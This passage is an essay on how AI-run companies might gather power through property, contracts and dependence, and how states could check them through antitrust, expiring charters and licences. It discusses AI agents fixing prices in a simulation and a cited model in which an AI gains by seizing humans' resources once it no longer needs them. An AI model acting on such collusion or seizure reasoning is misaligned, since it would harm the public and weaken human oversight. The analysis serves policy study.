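On this view, the danger is that a few people become extremely powerful. Most people own little capital, so they would lose influence while shareholders, executives and heads of government gained it. Davidson guesses that if AI systems do what their developers intend, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing it or AI systems turning out to have harmful goals after all. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

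Shareholders' control over a firm is a serious problem for the idea that AI-run entities hold power. In the port example, the shareholders could replace the AI system or sell the firm in any of the ten years. If they succeeded, the power was theirs all along, and the authority had simply been dealing with a private monopoly.

But owning something is different from controlling it. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Similarly, shareholders who received a dividend every year and no longer understood the business might own the firm but approve whatever its AI proposed.

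The history of kings also gives some reason to doubt that shareholders would lose power slowly and peacefully. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne to an invasion. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers more quietly, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James. If shareholders are anything like kings, some of them would notice they were losing power and fight back.

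In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the broader objection that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies and changed how those technologies developed. People respond to what they believe is coming, so they may act long before AI systems can do what they fear. For example, lorry drivers at the port might strike in year 3 because they had heard about another port.

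The charge is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Still, Jedlička is right that they give conflict too small a role. Opposition may fail and could make the change more violent, but it makes the smooth course of the port example less likely, since drivers, residents and rival firms would have had ten years to object.

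### Would competition prevent it?

Milei replied to Harari that companies have to compete. Whether competition would restrain AI-run companies depends partly on who supplies their AI. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a leading model is very expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs very little. A company with more users may also collect more data, build a better model with it and attract more users still.

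Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that AI companies no longer compete to gather the most data, but to build the best virtual environments in which models learn by attempting tasks. Having many users is presumably less of an advantage in building these environments. They also note that the industry innovates quickly with only a few firms, and suspect that a little market power helps because the prospect of high profits funds research.

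If they are right, an AI-run company could not keep the best AI to itself. A rival at the port could rent a system just as good as the incumbent's. The system would help it plan routes and negotiate contracts, but would not create more land beside the quay. Competition among AI makers doesn't rule out monopolies in things that are hard to copy, such as depots, patents or space in orbit. If good management became cheap for everyone, those assets might matter more.

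The American government wanted several launch companies, but SpaceX still came to dominate the market, and an AI-run company might do the same in its own market. AI-run companies might also agree not to compete, as the AI agents in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation did when they fixed prices.

Arbel and colleagues also expect the A-corps they propose to restrain one another. A-corps would trade with one another and profit from an orderly market, so if one turned against the legal order, the others would have a reason to help stop it. This is sensible, but companies have often profited from order without doing much to defend it, and a customer of the port firm would probably wait for someone else to complain.

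They answer the worry that A-corps would come to own much of the economy by asking, "Compared to what?" The profits from automation will go to someone, and under present arrangements that may well be the few companies that develop AI. A government could tax A-corps and share out the money. People would also keep the vote, and could use it, for example, to ban AI from critical industries or to let an A-corp grow only as it built a record of trustworthy behaviour.

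A democracy could pass all of these laws today. Passing them would be harder in the port's tenth year, when voters might elect a council that promised to ban lorries after 10 pm, but the council would still need the firm's depots. Voting is most effective early, when the firm is one of many and voters have no particular reason to think about it. A rule that limited a company's growth in advance would therefore be more useful than a right to intervene later, but legislators would have to pass it before anyone could point to much harm.

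### What the four mechanisms depend on

Ownership and contracts give a company power only while somebody enforces them. If courts stopped protecting the port firm's depots, rivals could move in, and importers could ignore their three-year agreements. Without its depots and contracts, few would depend on the firm, and it would have less to offer officials. An AI-run company would therefore have good reason to support a legal system that protects other people's property as well as its own.

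*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this reason could disappear. The right to own property and make contracts supports trade between people and an AI only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules. In the paper's model, this protects people as long as the AI's dependence on them and what it would lose in a conflict add up to more than the share of resources people need.

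Suppose, in invented units, that people's help is worth 6 to the AI, that it would lose 5 in a conflict with them, and that the resources they need are worth 10 to it. The AI would lose 11 and gain 10 by taking those resources, so it doesn't take them. If machines later do most of the work and people's help is worth only 1, the AI would lose 6 and still gain 10, so it would benefit from taking them.

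The model treats the AI as a single party that wants what people have, a strong assumption when many companies run on different systems. It also assumes that AI systems can maintain their own power stations and factories. A firm that still needs lorry drivers, a bank and a court to enforce its leases is far less self-sufficient.

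## What can a state do about private power it never granted?

A state can rewrite the property and contract laws on which most private power rests. It can also break up, nationalise or license a company it never chartered. Governments have done all of this to companies run by people. But these remedies require a government to act, often for years and against an opponent with good lawyers, whereas a charter with an end date lapses unless somebody renews it.

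### Property as a kind of government

Two American writers of the 1920s argued that private power is usually backed by the state. One of them, Robert Hale of Columbia University, considered a worker who has no money and has to eat in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). Property law forbids the worker to eat any particular food without its owner's consent, even though no law forbids eating in general. He can't grow his own food because every field has an owner too, and he can't make goods to sell without somebody else's machines. He therefore works for an employer on the employer's terms. Hale concluded that the law had coerced him into the job.

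Roman lawyers separated *dominium*, a person's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), the philosopher Morris Cohen replied that owning something means being able to keep others away from it, so anyone who needs it has to do what the owner wants. Hence "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". Owners can even tax, in a sense, because a court that entitles a gas company to a 6 per cent return reserves for that company part of what people will produce in future.

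Neither man thought this made property wrong. Hale warned that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and Cohen thought people would always need some form of government. But Cohen thought the public could set conditions on property, as it does on other kinds of rule. He compared the owner of a city tenement to a public official who has to light the halls and mend the roof, and lives on fees from the tenants.

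On this view, the AI-run firm at the port has something close to a grant. A legislature could change the law that protects its depots, for instance by requiring them to accept anyone's containers at a fixed price. Illinois did something similar in the 1870s. Nine firms controlled Chicago's grain warehouses and agreed on prices each year, so the state set a maximum price. Ira Munn and George Scott, who ran one of the warehouses as partners and had no corporate charter for the state to revoke, challenged the law and lost in the US Supreme Court in 1877.

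Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, objects that Cohen makes property and state power look like a simple trade-off. Owners often want more help from the state, especially against strangers. This strengthens Cohen's case as applied to the port firm, which would need courts and police more as it acquired depots.

In *Reining in Big Tech Corporations* (2026), Susan Watson, a law professor in Auckland, extends the argument to the company itself. She points out that states let companies own other companies, so one pool of capital can control many more. A legislature could withdraw that right, but doing so might achieve less than she hopes, since Standard Oil's owners managed without it in Ohio by using a trust.

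### Power with no law behind it

Hale noticed an exception to his own argument. Workers can pressure an employer by threatening to leave, and the law neither creates nor destroys that power. An AI manager could have this kind of power as well as power that comes from property. If a court gave the port firm's depots to the city, the city would control the land and the cranes, but it would still need something to schedule 600,000 containers a year. Officials can't seize a striking worker's skill. They could seize a copy of the firm's software, but that would help only if the software worked properly for its new owners.

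Some software works without relying on property law. Tornado Cash, a blockchain program, mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it under a law that lets the president block foreigners' property. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the core of the program was not property, because nobody could own it, alter it or keep other people from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the next year.

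The court's reasoning fits Cohen's definition, since he thought the right to exclude others was the essence of property. There was no owner's right for the state to withdraw. The state could still prosecute people, and in 2025 a jury convicted one of the program's developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. An AI system that worked the same way and had no human developers within reach would be much harder for a state to act against. But it would struggle to run a port, because other people would use its depots and cranes if the law let them.

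### Laws that protect everybody

Like company law, property law is awkward to withdraw from a single holder. A sensible legislature would not repeal the law of trespass to weaken the port firm, because that law also protects every house in the city. Legislators would have to make a special rule for the firm instead, and constitutions restrict such rules.

In 2000 New York passed a law forbidding one electricity company, Consolidated Edison, to charge customers for the cost of an outage at its nuclear plant. Two years later a federal appeals court struck the law down as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. Legislators may still name a company in a law if their aim is to prevent harm rather than to punish. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it, and the courts upheld the law. President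 Trump put off enforcing it for a year. In January 2026 a group of mostly American investors took over most of TikTok's American business, and ByteDance kept just under a fifth.

A legislature can also write a general rule that covers only companies above a certain size, which few companies reach. The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union and a very high turnover or market value. The European Commission first applied it in 2023, to six companies. A similar rule for AI-run companies could set its threshold by the share of a port's containers that would have nowhere to go if the company stopped operating. Legislators would have to choose the threshold before they knew which company would cross it, so that company would find it harder to complain that they had singled it out.

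Compensation is another obstacle, because the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays a fair price. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth $4.11 trillion in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Buying it would cost more than half of what the federal government spends in a year.

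Cohen thought that justice did not always require a state to compensate property owners. When a state abolished slavery, he was inclined to agree with Emerson that it should compensate the slaves before the owners. Prohibition destroyed many millions of dollars' worth of brewing and distilling property, but he doubted that the brewers deserved compensation. The shock was worse for bartenders, who had no property to lose but had to find new work late in life. Still, he accepted that states should generally pay, because people need to feel secure in what they own. He left it to others to say exactly when a state may refuse.

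Compensation can be low when a company depends on the state. In February 2008 the British government nationalised Northern Rock, a failing bank, within a week of announcing its decision. Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support, and he valued the shares at nothing. The shareholders complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost. Like the East India Company in 1772, Northern Rock had run short of money. An AI-run company with large profits would be in a much better position.

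A state also has little control over property in other countries. Hale's essay ends with people who depend on resources controlled by a foreign government. They can't vote there, so they ask their own governments to put pressure on it. Similarly, a country whose port firm ran on computers abroad could seize the depots but would need another government to act on the computers. The TikTok law had this problem, because Chinese export rules covered the app's recommendation algorithm and Congress couldn't order China to approve a sale.

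The United States could order app stores in the country to drop TikTok, though, which gave ByteDance a strong reason to negotiate. A country with many customers can put a lot of pressure on a company by threatening to cut it off from them. A small country would find this harder, particularly if it needed the company more than the company needed its market.

### Standard Oil, AT&T and Google

Antitrust law applies to companies generally, but a court can use it against a single company after a trial. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, makes it illegal to monopolise trade between states, but not to be large. In 1966 the Supreme Court said that growth from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" was lawful. An AI-run company that ran its depots well and bought others from willing sellers might therefore become dominant without breaking this law, although its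 three-year contracts could be challenged under it.

The federal government sued Standard Oil of New Jersey in November 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in May 1911. That December the company gave its shareholders shares in thirty-three other companies, so the same people now owned thirty-four companies instead of one. John D. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of each, and he became much richer as share prices rose sharply.

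For some years the new companies mostly kept to their old territories, but they no longer took orders from New York. Before the break-up, headquarters had refused $1 million for a new kind of refining plant that would get more petrol from each barrel. The Indiana company built it after the break-up. Standard's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90 per cent to roughly two-thirds by 1911, because new companies had found oil in Texas and elsewhere.

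The case against the telephone company AT&T took longer. The Justice Department sued in November 1974, accusing it of using its local networks to shut out competitors in long-distance calls and equipment. AT&T settled in January 1982, and two years later it gave up its twenty-two local companies, which became seven regional ones. It lost about three-quarters of its assets but kept its long-distance business, its factories and most of its laboratories. Customers could now choose among long-distance companies, but each regional company still had a near-monopoly on local calls. By the end of 2006 one of the seven had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken AT&T's name.

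Part of AT&T's power came from government, since state regulators had protected many of its local monopolies for decades. But the government didn't have to remove those protections to break up the company, because the Sherman Act applied whether AT&T had them or not.

The government has now sued Google twice under the same Act and has won both cases without getting a break-up. In the first case, which concerned Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts in September 2025 and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* quotes him as writing that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints.

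Google is still allowed to pay phone makers to make its search engine the default. State governments have complained to the appeals court that Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

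The second case concerned advertisements on other companies' websites. Google owns AdX, the exchange where advertisers bid for space, and the software that many publishers use to sell that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, but on 2 September 2026 she refused to order a sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

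*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) criticises the judge's reasons for rejecting a sale. She thought that a sale would be too complicated, that the government should already have found a buyer, and that AI might soon disrupt the market. Digiday adds that she had worried during the trial about how long a sale would take. Microsoft was an obvious buyer but would face an antitrust review of its own, and Google's appeals could delay a sale for years.

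Google must instead let competitors' products connect to its own and stop favouring its own exchange. These rules will last six years, although the government had asked for fifteen. The Department of Justice (2026) still presented the ruling as a victory, partly because Google's executives had offered new concessions on the witness stand. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission, which has examined the same conduct, thinks instead that only a sale of part of the business would fix the problem.

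| Case | Legal basis | Complaint | Remedy | Time taken | What the company or its owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Sherman Act | November 1906 | Break-up, December 1911 | 5 years | The same shareholders owned all the new companies |
| AT&T | Sherman Act | November 1974 | Break-up, January 1984 | 9 years | Long-distance network, factories, most laboratories |
| Google, search | Sherman Act | October 2020 | Rules on conduct, September 2025 | Nearly 5 years, with appeals to come | Search engine, Chrome, Android |
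| Google, advertising | Sherman Act | January 2023 | Rules on conduct, September 2026 | 3 years and 7 months | The exchange and the publishers' software |

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three recent attempts to break up big technology companies, all of which failed. The third was against Meta, which won its case outright in 2025. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay published in January 2026, blames a mismatch of resources, describing government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" when they apply existing law to technology companies. That doesn't fit the Google cases very well, because the government's lawyers proved both monopolies. They lost when they asked for a break-up, and at that stage it helped Google that so many people relied on it. The company told the court that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second and "absolutely has to keep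 working".

An AI-run company could use the same argument, and a judge would have even more reason to accept it if hospitals or ports depended on the company. The company would also have several years to grow during the case. ABC News reported that Alphabet's share price has risen 45 per cent since the search remedy, so investors don't seem to think the rules on its conduct will hurt it much.

Breaking up an AI-run company might also achieve less than breaking up one run by people. The companies split from Standard Oil had the same shareholders but different managers, who eventually began to compete. If a court split the port firm into ten companies and each used a copy of the old AI system, the ten copies might make the same decisions without communicating. The court would have to order some of the companies to use a different system and check that they did.

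### Expiry and repeal

Cohen thought that any existing form of property has "a claim to continue" until someone can show that changing it is worth the effort. When a charter has an end date, its supporters must instead show that renewing it is worthwhile. The difference matters most when a legislature struggles to agree on anything.

Suppose that legislators review a company's power every four years and have a one-in-five chance of assembling a majority at each review, whether to renew the power or to remove it. The power then has a 20 per cent chance of surviving the first review if it expires unless renewed, and an 80 per cent chance if it continues unless removed.

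| Reviews so far | Chance of surviving if it expires unless renewed | Chance of surviving if it continues unless removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

On average, the expiring power ends after little more than one review, and the continuing power after five reviews, or twenty years. The last column, which shows that the continuing power probably ends eventually, assumes that the legislature has the same one-in-five chance of removing it at each review. A company that keeps its power for another four years can use that time to hire lobbyists and gain customers, so the chance of removing it may well fall.

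The Second Bank of the United States shows how much an end date can matter. Congress chartered it in 1816 for twenty years. In 1832 both houses voted to renew the charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill and his opponents didn't have the votes to override him. If the charter had been permanent, Jackson would have needed Congress to repeal it, and Congress had just voted the other way. Because the charter had an end date, one determined man could end the bank's federal powers by refusing to sign. (The bank then got a charter from Pennsylvania and carried on until it failed in 1841.)

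Legislatures sometimes renew a power without hesitation, though. The States General kept renewing the Dutch East India Company's charter with little real debate. If legislators are so used to a company, or so dependent on it, that they renew its power nineteen times in twenty, an expiring power has a 77 per cent chance of surviving five reviews, compared with 33 per cent for the continuing power in the table. An end date therefore helps most while the legislature could still manage without the company. After that, it gives legislators a regular chance to ask for better terms, which is useful but much weaker than a threat to let the power lapse.

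Most of an AI-run company's power would fall under the rule for property. The port firm's title to its depots would never need renewal, so the city could lose control simply because its council was too divided to act. If the council could only occasionally assemble a majority, it would do better to use that majority to change the rule than to win one dispute with the firm. For example, it could lease land on the quay for ten years at a time instead of selling it.

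### Two American bills

Two proposals from 2026 start from opposite defaults. Both are about AI models rather than companies run by AI systems, but the same choice of default would arise for such companies.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has said it will rewrite another part, which would override some state laws.

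Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI in advance, along with any system that has certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. A developer who thought the ban was mistaken would have to persuade Congress to change it.

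Anthropic's approach would be better than no law, since officials could go to court without waiting for a new majority in Congress. But the word "imminent" doesn't fit power that builds up slowly very well. The port firm never did anything that threatened an immediate catastrophe, and in its tenth year the worst danger was what would happen if it stopped work. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly argues that most AI rules apply late in a system's life, when the effects of early design choices have already spread and are hard to undo.

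A ban in advance avoids this problem but is likely to stop some useful systems too, especially if its list of forbidden traits is broad. Reason's headline suggests that the list would cover AI that people already use. To pass the ban, its supporters need the same rare majority as anyone else who wants Congress to act, and so far they do not have it.

### Licences that come afterwards

A state can create a grant by requiring a licence for something people already do without one. The licence holder's power is then partly delegated, and the state can limit or revoke the licence as it could a charter.

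In 1926, a court ruled that the US government couldn't assign wavelengths to radio stations under existing law. Stations moved to whatever wavelength they liked and interfered with each other's broadcasts. An Illinois court then held that the *Chicago Tribune*'s station had gained a right to its wavelength by using it, much as the judges in *Sandys* had suggested that possession could give the East India Company a right to its trade. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which ended every existing licence after sixty days. To get a new one, a station had to sign away any claim to a wavelength based on earlier use.

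The broadcasters had good reason to sign, because a station was worth little if its listeners heard two programmes at once, and only the government could keep other stations off its wavelength. The bigger stations did particularly well, because the new regulator gave them most of the best wavelengths. A powerful company may accept a licence if it also gets protection from its competitors. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, had welcomed state regulation twenty years earlier for much the same reason.

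This makes a late licence risky for the state. The licence may give legal protection to a position that competitors could have attacked, and it gives the holder a promise to appeal to, as the East India Company did in 1783. The waiver in the Radio Act dealt with the second problem, and Utah's agreements with its prescribing companies contain a similar term, but neither would prevent the licence from keeping out competitors.

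A company that gets nothing from a licence may leave. In 2015 New York began to require one for cryptocurrency businesses, and Kraken, a large exchange, stopped serving customers there. It could leave because it had customers elsewhere. Leaving would be harder if banks and suppliers everywhere refused to deal with an unlicensed company. Arbel and colleagues hope to bring AI systems into their register through this kind of refusal.

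The city's chance of imposing a licence at the port would depend mostly on when it tried. In year 4 the city could have sent the firm away if the firm refused, but by year 10 it needed the firm's depots. The firm might still accept a licence then, but it could ask for something in return, and it would probably most want a promise that nobody else could build a depot.
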